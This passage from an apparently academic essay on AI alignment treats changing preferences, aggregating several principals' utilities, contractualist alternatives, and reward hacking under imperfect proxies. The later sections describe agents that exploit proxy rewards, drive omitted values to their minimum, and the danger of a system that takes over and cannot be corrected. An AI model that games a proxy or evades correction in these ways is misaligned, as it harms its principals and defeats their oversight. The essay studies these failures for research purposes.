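Some later work accepts that influence is unavoidable and tries to limit it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice. They divide a person's preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of her identity, and abstract values. Their system would maximise an estimate of her well-being over time, subject to limits on how it may change her. One limit caps the conflict that may build up between the layers, and another caps how much she may regret the whole course of events, judged by her final preferences.

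The first limit makes sense for Alice, another of Carroll and colleagues' examples. For her health, she tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, then later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the second request expresses a craving and the first a commitment, the assistant has a reason to treat them differently. Neither limit protects Bob much, because he regrets nothing, and if his conversion is thorough, his layers may agree perfectly. Protecting him depends on Kanwal and Tran's further idea of restricting how far a system may shift someone's preferences and beliefs. Someone must decide how much change to allow, and a limit based only on the amount of change would also restrict the piano teacher.

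*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, also argues that alignment can't remain an objective that developers set once during training. It describes a framework by Klassen and colleagues that assesses how satisfied each party is over a whole course of events instead of after each output. This suits people who would accept a bad week to have a better year, but if a party's preferences change during the year, the designer still has to choose which preferences to use in the assessment.

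### Whose wishes have authority?

Sometimes the principal asks for a frozen copy. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will automatically give the land away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, whatever he says later. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man who asks as a corrupted later self and not as him. In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

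His wife has good reason to refuse. The young man foresaw this request, so it is no evidence that he would have released her from her promise. But the older man has to live with the result, and he may have learned something since then. Our sympathy for the younger man probably also comes largely from our concern for the peasants. If he had sworn at twenty to eat herring every Friday and made her promise to hold him to that, few of us would want her to insist on it when he was fifty.

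Parfit distinguishes desires that are conditional on their own persistence from desires that are not. A woman who wants to swim this evening normally wants to only if she will still feel like it when the time comes, but the nobleman wants the peasants to have the land whether or not he still wants it then. If Ana's taste for the mountains is conditional, even this year's utility function assigns no value to sending her there next year against her will. In that case, the engineer was wrong to record "mountains, 10" without the condition, and a more accurate copy would have ranked the sea higher once she did, without any update.

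I think this accounts for most everyday changes of taste. But the engineer has to find out which of her desires are conditional. He can't learn this from her holidays this year, because she goes to the mountains either way, so he would have to ask. This is easier with Alice and the nobleman, who each name a particular future request and ask someone to refuse it. Even then, the nobleman's wife has a veto over only one document, while a robot with a frozen copy of his whole utility function would hold him to everything he cared about at twenty.

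When desires are not conditional, the earlier and later selves really disagree. Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes that a person whose values change should decide by a weighted average of the utility functions of her past, present and future selves. If the selves' utilities share a common scale, the weights determine where Ana goes next summer, as they determined whether the house buyer chose the cottage or the flat. Ana goes to the mountains if this year's self has more weight than next year's, and to the sea if it has less.

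Once someone has chosen the weights, the average is a single utility function, and an agent could match it in the strict sense. It would then be aligned with a function that Ana may never have. An agent that can influence her could also affect which future self enters the average, and might steer her towards one who is easy to please. The engineer could prevent this by counting only the selves Ana would have become without the agent. But that is close to the natural-shifts notion, under which a good therapist would get no credit for a change her patient was later glad of.

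## Can one agent match the utility functions of several principals?

Suppose Ana and Ben share a robot that books their holidays, and they always travel together. Let u₁ be Ana's utility function, u₂ Ben's and v the robot's. To match both of them, the robot needs v = a₁u₁ + b₁ and v = a₂u₂ + b₂, with a₁ and a₂ positive. Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives

u₁ = (a₂/a₁)u₂ + (b₂ − b₁)/a₁

If a robot's utility function matches those of two principals, Ana and Ben, then Ana's function is a positive affine transformation of Ben's, and they must rank all lotteries the same way. If they rank even one pair of lotteries differently, no robot can match them both. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) concludes that alignment is always relative to a principal, so the same system can be well aligned for one person and misaligned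 for another.

An agent that serves both principals must therefore relate to their utility functions in some way other than matching them. A modest requirement is that the agent be indifferent between two options whenever all its principals are. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed that this requirement has surprisingly strong consequences.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem has three conditions:

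- Each principal's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so principal i has a utility function uᵢ.
- The agent's preferences satisfy them too, so it has a utility function v.
- Whenever every principal is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the agent. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

If all three hold, the agent's utility function is a weighted sum of its principals' functions plus a constant: v = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c. The weights w₁ to wₙ are the same for every outcome. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities in each lottery.

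Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, note that Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, and they give a simple replacement. Its main idea works on four possible holidays for Ana and Ben:

| | Ana | Ben | Sum | Sum with Ana's numbers multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountains | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Sea | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lake | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 6.6 |
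| Home | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 4.4 |

A coin toss between the mountains and the sea has an expected utility of 0.5 for each of them, and so does a coin toss between the lake and home. They are therefore both indifferent between the two coin tosses, and the robot must be too. This means that v(mountains) + v(sea) = v(lake) + v(home), so the robot's values for the first three holidays determine its value for home.

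Some choice of w₁, w₂ and c produces those first three values, whatever they are, because there are three independent equations in three unknowns. The same weighted sum also gives the right value for home, because Ana's and Ben's numbers satisfy the same equation as the robot's. With more principals and outcomes, the proof sets aside every outcome that balances against others in this way and fits the weights to the rest. The resulting weighted sum then gives the right values for the outcomes set aside too.

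Nothing so far requires the weights to be positive. A robot with the function −u₁ − u₂ is indifferent whenever Ana and Ben both are, yet it keeps them at home when both would rather go to the lake. A robot that is indifferent between all outcomes also meets the condition, with weights of 0. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) keeps the condition this weak so that an agent may act against a sociopath's wishes when everyone else is indifferent.

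Positive weights require a stronger condition, called strong Pareto. If every principal finds one lottery at least as good as another, the agent must too, and if at least one of them also strictly prefers it, so must the agent. Compare the lake with a gamble that gives a 60 per cent chance of the sea and a 40 per cent chance of the mountains. Ben values the lake and the gamble equally, at 0.6. Ana values the lake at 0.6 and the gamble at 0.4, so the robot must prefer the lake. The robot's utility for the lake is 0.2w₁ higher than for the gamble, so w₁ must be positive. A similar gamble shows that w₂ is positive too.

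A real agent would probably break these conditions occasionally. But *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that an agent that violates the Pareto condition only slightly still has a utility function close to a weighted sum.

Weighted sums also turn up without any assumption about the agent's preferences. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) proves that every such policy maximises some weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, with no negative weights. To see why, we can plot each policy as a point, with Ana's expected utility on one axis and Ben's on the other. Since the robot can toss a coin between any two policies, the points fill a shape with no dents. The Pareto-optimal policies lie along its upper right edge, and at each of them a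 straight line can touch the shape without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives the weights.

### Choosing the weights

With equal weights, the robot books the lake, which scores 1.2. Multiplying Ana's numbers by 10 changes none of her own choices, but the mountains then score 10 and the lake 6.6, so the robot books the mountains. On the original scales, the robot books the lake as long as Ana has between 40 and 60 per cent of the total weight. It books the mountains if she has more and the sea if she has less.

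Equal weights have no meaning until somebody fixes the scales of the utility functions, because we can make any positive weights equal by rescaling the functions. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes the same point about a version of the theorem for very large populations, which cannot guarantee equal weights unless the size of each person's utilities has a meaning of its own.

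Harsanyi argued for equal weights with a thought experiment. In this case, you would choose a holiday for the pair with an equal chance of turning out to be Ana, with her tastes, or Ben, with his. A rational person would maximise the average of their utilities. But to take the average, you have to know how being Ana in the mountains compares with being Ben by the sea, and neither of them has preferences that settle this.

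A more mechanical answer is to normalise the utilities, giving each principal's worst option 0 and best option 1 before adding them. We then have to decide which options to include. Peitler and Schlag approach this question through Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which rules out any method of combining individual rankings that meets a short list of reasonable demands. One demand is that people's preferences about unavailable options should make no difference. They point out that Arrow also assumed, without listing it, that removing an option never changes how the remaining ones compare.

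They relax each assumption in turn, while requiring strong Pareto, equal treatment of individuals and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. In both cases, the only method left is to add normalised utilities. If the menu may matter, the normalisation uses each individual's best and worst options on the menu. If preferences about unavailable options may matter, it uses each individual's best and worst options among all those possible in that setting.

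An example from David Pearce shows how much the choice of outcomes to normalise over matters. Four kindergarten children get 1,001 toys each under option x and 1,000 each under option y. A fifth child has a fatal illness, and only y includes the cure. If we normalise each child's utilities over these two options alone, each of the first four gives x a score of 1 and y a score of 0, so x wins by four to one. With only two options, this method is a majority vote. If we also include outcomes in which one of the other children dies, the extra toy makes only a small difference to each of their scores. Then x scores 4 and y scores nearly 5, so y wins.

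But the wider method depends on what counts as possible. Suppose Ana dreams of a trip to Antarctica that nobody can book, which she would value at 4 on her original scale and Ben at 0. If the engineer includes it anyway, all of Ana's other numbers are divided by four. The mountains now score 0.25, the lake 0.75 and the sea 1, so Ben gets his first choice because Ana wants a trip she can't take. Normalising is a defensible convention for sharing out influence, but it doesn't measure whose holiday matters more.

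### Does the sum add up anything important?

Harsanyi took his theorem as support for utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise people's total welfare. Sen objected that a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities need not be a sum of welfare. John Weymark, who developed the objection, summarises it in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005) by saying that expected utility theory supplies only a ranking of options, whereas utilitarianism needs amounts of welfare. We could describe Ana's and Ben's preferences just as accurately with the squares of their expected utilities, and then the robot's function would no longer be a sum of theirs.

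Suppose welfare really is the square of utility, so that the lake gives Ana and Ben 0.36 units each. Total welfare is then 0.72 at the lake and 1 at either the mountains or the sea, so a utilitarian who adds up welfare will rank the lake below both. If she also satisfies the independence axiom, she will rank the lake below a coin toss between the mountains and the sea. But Ana and Ben both prefer the lake to the coin toss, so she is overruling a preference they share.

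In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) use this kind of conflict to give a general reply to Sen. They start with an observer who ranks riskless outcomes by adding up welfare, measured independently of any gambles. They prove that if the observer can extend this ranking to lotteries while respecting Harsanyi's conditions, the welfare numbers must be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Any other observer who meets the conditions must then maximise a weighted sum of welfare. The reply does not apply to someone who would rather give up the conditions, and the weights can still be unequal.

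In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves thinks most of the dispute is about words. She argues that before decision theory, nobody had a definite scale in mind when they spoke of amounts of well-being, so Harsanyi was free to supply one.

The objection is weaker against an agent that serves preferences than against a moral theory. A robot that gambles on behalf of Ana and Ben has to use their von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers, or it will sometimes choose the coin toss that neither wants. Sen's doubt still applies to the weights, though. To say that Ana's loss at the lake is as large as Ben's, we need to compare something other than their attitudes to gambles.

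### When the principals disagree about the facts

Harsanyi assumes that the principals agree on the probabilities. Critch and Russell drop this assumption in an example where Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30, and neither cares about its colour. But Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

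Splitting the cake gives Alice and Bob 20 each. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer this policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

No robot with fixed weights can carry out the bet. If Alice's utility has weight r and Bob's has weight 1 − r, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, splitting it scores 20, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 30(1 − r). So whatever the cake's colour, the robot gives it to Alice when r is above two thirds, gives it to Bob when r is below one third, and splits it in between. At the two boundaries the robot is indifferent and could let the colour break the tie, but one principal would still expect at most 20.

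Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal robot must judge each principal's prospects by that principal's own beliefs, and must multiply each principal's weight by the probability that principal gave to what the robot then observes. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has 90 per cent of the total weight, so she gets the whole cake. If each had been only 60 per cent sure, whoever was right would have had 60 per cent of the weight, and the robot would have split the cake. If principals share the same beliefs, their relative weights never change, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

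The calculation has the same form as Bayes' rule for updating beliefs. The robot behaves as though a coin toss at the start had decided whether only Alice's cake or only Bob's would count, and as though each new observation were evidence about how the coin landed. So the robot has a single utility function, but a strange one that matches neither principal's.

Philippe Mongin proved in the 1990s that a more ordinary function would not work. As Peitler and Schlag describe the result, when the principals differ in beliefs as well as tastes, a group's preferences cannot both respect the Pareto condition and come from one set of probabilities and one utility function. In the cake example, respecting the preferences that Alice and Bob share requires weights of nine to one in her favour if the cake is red, and nine to one in his if it is green. The robot's own probability for red multiplies both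 of their utilities equally, so it can't change either ratio. A single utility function for shares of cake has the same ratio whatever the colour, so it can't respect those shared preferences unless it gives one of the principals no weight.

One response is to question whether the robot should honour the bet. If the cake is in fact equally likely to be either colour, the bet is worth 15 to each principal, less than the 20 each would get by splitting the cake. They agree on the bet only because at least one of them is badly wrong. Greaves cites an argument by Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have authority over their tastes, but that their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference. Pitis suggests judging every principal's prospects by one set of probabilities, such as the agent's. A well-informed robot would then divide the cake.

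*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives a practical reason for letting the principals bet. The parties might be two nations deciding whether to share a very powerful AI system or race to build separate ones. Each will find a shared system more attractive if it expects to gain influence as its own forecasts come true. That may help them reach an agreement, but a nation whose forecasts fail can lose nearly all its influence. Suppose the nations begin with equal weights and disagree about three separate events as sharply as Alice and Bob did about the cake. If one is right every time, it ends up with 729 times the other's weight. The loser would then have a strong reason to break the agreement, and might be justified in doing so.

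### When one principal is more patient

Principals can agree on all the facts and still differ in how much they care about the future. Pitis illustrates the problem with someone torn between work and play, and the same numbers can describe a robot with two owners. Each day it can either play chess with Ana, which gives her a reward of 0.5, or dig the garden, which gives Ben 0.3. Ana's discount factor is 0.5 a day and Ben's is 0.9. If the robot adds up their returns with equal weights, its options look like this:

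| Plan | Total |
|---|---|
| Chess every day | 1.00 |
| Digging every day | 3.00 |
| One day of chess, then digging | 3.20 |
| Two days of chess, then digging | 3.18 |

The robot plays chess today and plans to start digging tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same table, so it plays chess again and puts off the digging for another day. It ends up playing chess forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

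Pitis proves that no choice of fixed weights solves this in general. Suppose the robot must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, respect Pareto indifference, give every principal some influence, and not change its preferences about the future as time passes. If Ana is indifferent between two policies, only Ben's preferences can decide between them, so the robot has to discount the difference as Ben does. If Ben is indifferent, it has to discount as Ana does. The robot can do both only if Ana and Ben have the same discount factor.

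The solution is to let the weights depend on the past. After each step, the robot multiplies each principal's weight by that principal's discount factor. On the second day Ana's weight is 0.5 and Ben's is 0.9. Digging from then on scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while one more game followed by digging scores 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the robot digs. It needs to remember only one extra number for each principal. But its reward for a game of chess now depends on how much time has passed, so unlike Ana's and Ben's rewards, it is no longer a function of the original state and action.

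This robot carries out the plan that was best on the first day, which is hard on Ana. After ten days, her weight relative to Ben's is below 0.3 per cent of its starting value. On the first day she would hardly have minded, because she cared little about games so far ahead. But on the eleventh day she wants a game as much as ever. Pitis proposes a compromise called historical discounting, in which the weights keep drifting back towards their starting values. The robot then sticks to its plans for a while but isn't bound indefinitely by the plan it made on the first day.

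### Agreement instead of a sum

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that an AI system should maximise a sum of this kind even if somebody could settle the weights. One reason is that developers often treat the comparisons that train a chatbot as coming from one person, although many people made them. According to research they cite, this amounts to using the Borda count, a voting rule that scores options by their place in each voter's ranking and ignores how strongly voters prefer one option to another. Developers may also ask the wrong question. If they ask users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that writes out copyrighted stories, most may say yes, but that doesn't settle whether the chatbot should do it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto in such a case.

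Their other objections concern a single powerful system that works out everyone's preferences and optimises the total. Like a central planner, it would have too much information to gather and too many plans to compare, difficulties economists have discussed for a century. It would also concentrate enormous power. And the companies and governments able to build it have little incentive to make it impartial.

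Here too, the proposal is to replace preferences with negotiated standards, which now have to protect people other than the user. A self-driving car, for instance, would follow the rules of the road. This approach is called contractualist, after the tradition in moral philosophy that bases rules on what people could reasonably agree to. Ana and Ben might agree that the robot should never book a holiday either of them hates, without deciding whether her preference for mountains counts for more than his preference for the sea.

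People may fail to agree on standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a system could follow the standards people would have agreed to, and that each party can use its own system when that system hardly affects outsiders. They also expect people to find it easier to agree on a few rules than on a scale for ranking every outcome. That seems right for traffic rules, but it is less obvious for a system that both parties must share and that affects them in opposite ways.

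Defenders of aggregation can answer that constitutions and agreements still require weighing people's preferences against each other. Halpern (2026) observes in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a written constitution for an AI system combines people's preferences about principles, and that somebody still has to decide what happens when the principles conflict. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), which develops the agreement-based approach for systems with limited time and computing power, assumes that the aim of agreement is mutual benefit, measured by the parties' preferences or welfare, perhaps combined in some non-standard way.

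Critch and Russell show geometrically that any bargain that wastes nothing matches what a weighted sum would choose under some set of weights. If Ana and Ben negotiate and settle on the lake, for example, they have chosen what a weighted sum would choose with Ana's share of the weight anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent. Negotiation can therefore be a way to find weights, and arguably a better one than an engineer's guess. But the match holds only for bargains that waste nothing. A rule such as "no holiday that either of them hates" leaves several options open, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would accept some waste in exchange for rules that people can understand and check.

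Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object to the agreement itself, because a fair procedure may still produce a bad agreement if the parties hold bad values. Where bribery is a normal way to get things done, people might well negotiate an assistant that helps with bribes. Kazeev and Phan would have developers train every system for competence within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and let local preference decide only what those limits leave open. The bribery example is a good one, but somebody has to choose the limits, and people who reject them will see whoever chose them as one more party imposing its values.

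Both approaches also need a list of principals first. LaCroix distinguishes people who build, sell, regulate or use a system from those it merely affects. For example, when police use software to predict where crime will happen, the residents of the areas it picks out have the least power to correct it. A sum of utilities that omits those residents gives them a weight of 0, and so does an agreement that others reach without them.

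## How much is lost when the match is close but not exact?

Designers may give an agent a utility function that mostly matches the principal's but leaves out something she cares about or gets its importance slightly wrong. The agent then pursues a proxy for her true objective. The harm from a small error in the proxy depends on what the agent can do and how hard it optimises.

### Hackable and unhackable rewards

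Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a policy according to a proxy could make it worse according to the true reward. They call two reward functions hackable if some pair of policies is ranked in opposite orders by expected return under the two functions, and unhackable if there is no such pair. Two functions can be unhackable even if policies that tie under one have different expected returns under the other.

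The paper's example is a household robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, or (1, 1, 1), but the proxy leaves out the kitchen and is (1, 1, 0). If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the two functions never rank two sets of rooms in opposite order, so they are unhackable. The set that scores higher on the proxy includes more of the attic and bedroom. The other set can make up at most one room by including the kitchen, which only brings it level on the true reward.

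If the proxy leaves out the bedroom as well, it becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic then scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the principal would rather have two clean rooms than one. Ignoring differences in importance can also make a proxy hackable. The proxy (1, 1, 1) is safe if the true reward is (1, 1.5, 2), but not if it is (1, 1.5, 3). In the second case, cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning the kitchen on the proxy (2 versus 1) but lower on the true reward (2.5 versus 3).

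Now suppose the robot can also clean a room with some probability. The proxy (1, 1, 0) assigns 0.1 to a 10 per cent chance of cleaning the attic and 0 to cleaning the kitchen for certain. The principal values these policies at 0.1 and 1. The proxy now ranks them in the wrong order, although it was safe when the robot could only clean a room for certain or not at all.

### Why only an equivalent reward is always safe

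This is an instance of a general theorem. A reward function is trivial on a set of policies if it gives them all the same expected return, and two reward functions are equivalent on the set if they rank its policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues proved that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if a set of policies contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on the set are equivalent on it. A set contains an open set if it includes some policy and every policy with close enough action probabilities. The set of all policies meets this condition.

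The theorem holds because expected return is linear in a policy's visit counts. These are the discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. In the cleaning example, the visit counts are the chances of cleaning each of the three rooms. If each chance starts at 50 per cent, raising the attic's by 5 percentage points and lowering the kitchen's by 10 adds 0.05 to the proxy return and subtracts 0.05 from the true return.

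The return is linear in the counts, so for any non-trivial reward function, the same direction of change in the counts raises the return fastest everywhere. If two functions have different directions, some small change raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. In an open set the agent can make that change or its reverse, so the functions are hackable. The functions are unhackable only if their directions are the same, in which case they rank all policies identically.

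On the set of all policies, two reward functions are unhackable exactly when they are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the same order, or at least one is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same expected return. The paper's abstract and some other summaries misstate the theorem as requiring one of the functions to be constant. Any reward function and its double are unhackable because they are equivalent, even if neither is constant. A trivial function doesn't have to be constant either, since a reward that consists entirely of potential-based shaping is trivial but can vary from step to step.

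Looking only at policies that score well on the proxy doesn't help. A robot that always cleans the attic and bedroom but never the kitchen has a proxy return of 2 and a true return of 2. One that always cleans the attic and kitchen, and cleans the bedroom 95 per cent of the time, has a proxy return of 1.95 and a true return of 2.95. Both are within 0.05 of the best possible proxy return, but the one with the higher proxy return is much worse for the principal. Skalse and colleagues proved that the theorem applies to the set of all policies within a fixed distance of the best, however small, and to the set of nearly deterministic policies, such as those that choose one action at least 90 per cent of the time in every state.

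### When the agent has a short list of policies

The proxy was safe at first because the robot had only eight policies, one for each set of rooms. Finite sets of policies matter because any finite environment has a finite number of deterministic policies, which never randomise. Skalse and colleagues stated that if at least two policies in a finite set have different visit counts, then for any reward function there is a second function that is non-trivial, unhackable with the first and not equivalent to it.

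*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which extends the theory to agents with errors in their model of the world, corrects this result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a straight line. With only two policies they always do, and a reward function can only rank the first higher, rank the second higher or rank them equally. Two non-trivial reward functions must therefore either agree or reverse each other. This remains true after adding a policy that tosses a coin to choose between the two, because its expected reward is always exactly halfway between theirs.

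The proof of the corrected theorem starts from the true reward function and gradually changes its values until every preference between policies has reversed. Two policies can't switch order without first being tied. So if we stop the first time a strict preference becomes a tie, the new function ranks some policies equally that the true one didn't, but it reverses no preferences. When the policies' visit counts don't all lie on a line, we can choose the changes so that the policies aren't all tied when we stop.

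The theorem is of limited use to a designer, because finding the safe proxy this way requires knowing the true reward function. She may also be unable to choose which distinction between policies to give up. In an environment with two states and four deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues found a ranking in which a reward function could make the worst two policies equal, but none could make the middle two equal without making all four equal.

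### How large the loss can be

Hackability depends on how policies are ordered and doesn't measure how much the principal loses. Suppose the cleaning robot's proxy is (1.01, 1, 1). It is hackable, because a 99.5 per cent chance of cleaning the attic scores slightly more than cleaning the kitchen for certain. But the proxy never overstates a policy's true return by more than 0.01, so the principal can't lose more than that if the robot follows it. A constant proxy is unhackable with respect to every reward function, but it gives the robot no reason to clean anything.

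The loss is limited when the proxy is nearly right for every policy. Suppose that, on some scale, every policy's proxy return is within ε of its true return. The policy that looks best is then at most ε worse than it looks, and the truly best policy is at most ε better than it looks. Choosing by the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε of true return. If the error is up to ε in each step's reward, it can add up to ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). This is 20ε when γ is 0.9 and 200ε when γ is 0.99.

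The bound requires the proxy to be nearly right about every policy the agent could choose, including policies nobody has tried. The delivery robot's reward function is perfect inside the fence, but it falls far short of this requirement because it would give the robot a million points for driving into the pond. Designers usually know only that a proxy works well on familiar behaviour, which supports a weaker guarantee.

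Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive one from the correlation r between the proxy and true rewards under some reference policy, such as the one currently in use. Let g be the rise in average proxy reward when the agent switches to a new policy, measured in standard deviations. Let χ² measure how far the new policy's visits differ from the reference policy's, with 0 meaning no difference. The gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is then at least

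rg − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the guaranteed true gain is 0.2 if χ² is 2. If χ² is 5, the bound falls to −0.4, so the new policy may be worse than the reference policy. The bound also applies only if the new policy takes only actions that the reference policy sometimes takes. Otherwise, the correlation doesn't limit how bad the true reward can be.

### When the proxy leaves something out

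The bounds allow for large losses but don't show that they will happen. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes conditions under which large losses are certain. In its model, the world has several attributes, and the principal always wants more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point the agent can increase one only by reducing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The agent's proxy rises with some of the attributes and doesn't depend on the rest, and the agent keeps increasing the proxy's value until it reaches or approaches the highest possible level.

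They illustrate this with a website that recommends content. The principal's utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. No attribute can fall below 0, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers use a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being.

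| | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best for the principal | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Best on the proxy | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, optimizing the proxy helps the principal, because revenue and engagement are scarce and raising them a little reduces diversity only slightly. After the halfway point, each further gain on the proxy harms her more than it helps, and she ends up worse off than if nobody had switched the system on.

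Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in their first theorem that if the agent settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. Otherwise the agent could reduce one of them further and use the freed resources to raise its score. This outcome may be tolerable, and it nearly is in this case, where the minimum is 0.

Their second theorem gives a condition under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings the principal's utility down to any given level, however low, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough. The condition is that, for each level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good form a compact set. This means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. If the condition fails, some incomplete proxy and some course of optimisation avoid this result. Given some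 technical assumptions, the condition holds when returns diminish, so that the utility gained from each extra unit of resources spent on an attribute shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

The theorems cover proxies that omit an attribute, but not proxies that give one a slightly wrong weight, where the loss can be much smaller. Suppose the website's proxy counts all four attributes but gives revenue a weight of 1.1 instead of 1. The state that scores best on this proxy has a true utility of about 19.98, a loss of less than 0.1 per cent. If the proxy instead gives three attributes the right weight and omits the fourth, true utility falls to 17.3, a loss of 13 per cent. The theorems also don't cover an agent that stops when the result is good enough, or an omitted attribute that doesn't compete with the others for resources.

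The loss also depends on whether the principal can correct the agent. In the website example, the principal could have stopped the system or changed its proxy when all four attributes reached 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates to the proxy can guarantee improvement if it always covers the attributes that matter most at the time. The agent must also change the world slowly enough for the principal to react, and must not waste resources. If the agent might waste resources, the worst case is so bad that the principal does best to switch it off immediately. Another remedy is to have the agent leave unchanged every attribute that the proxy omits, but designers would have to do this even for attributes they may not have thought of.

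### Is human value fragile?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* that the same kind of omission could ruin the whole future. He imagined a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, so it replays a single ideal experience until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without having done either. A third makes real discoveries but places no value on conscious experience, so there may be nobody to enjoy them. In each case, he thought, losing one dimension of value makes the future worthless. He thought more than one error could do this, but not that every error would.

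Yudkowsky expected many readers to object that a very intelligent mind would notice its mistake. He replied that, by its own utility function, it would not have made one. Human boredom is a product of evolution, and an agent without it would explore only enough to find the best option, then repeat that option forever. The reply is strong on this point, because an agent that judges changes to its objective by its current objective won't restore a missing value by itself.

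Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, looks for a more formal argument based on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people optimise for it. Two utility functions may agree fairly well across familiar options, but extreme optimisation searches a much larger space, where the agreement may break down. If it breaks down completely, the option that ranks highest on the wrong function is no better for us than one picked at random. Carlsmith stresses that the argument is not airtight, because its supporters still have to explain when and why the agreement fails.

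Optimising a close proxy for the principal's utility function doesn't always fail. Suppose the true and proxy utilities of the available options follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9. An option that is 3 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy then has an expected true utility 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and one that is 10 above on the proxy is expected to be 9 above in true utility. Stronger optimisation therefore keeps raising expected true utility. The outcome is very different if the proxy enormously overstates the utility of a few options, because a thorough search will find those options first.

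Katja Grace doubts that Yudkowsky's examples are typical. As Carlsmith reports, she points out that the values in them differ slightly from ours in very particular ways. Each example removes a whole dimension of value, whereas an agent that learned its values from people might have all the dimensions and get many of the details a little wrong. The website example suggests that this distinction could matter a great deal, though nobody can say in advance that a learning system will make only mild mistakes.

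Grace also questions how much power the argument assumes. A flawed utility function is far more dangerous in an agent that quickly takes over the world and keeps its values forever. If AI systems instead become a large part of the economy while people can still modify and replace them, the outcome depends on whether people correct the errors faster than the errors do damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell set a similar condition for their slow, correctable robot. But people have to notice the damage before they can correct the errors, and they may have the most trouble monitoring the values that are hardest to write down.

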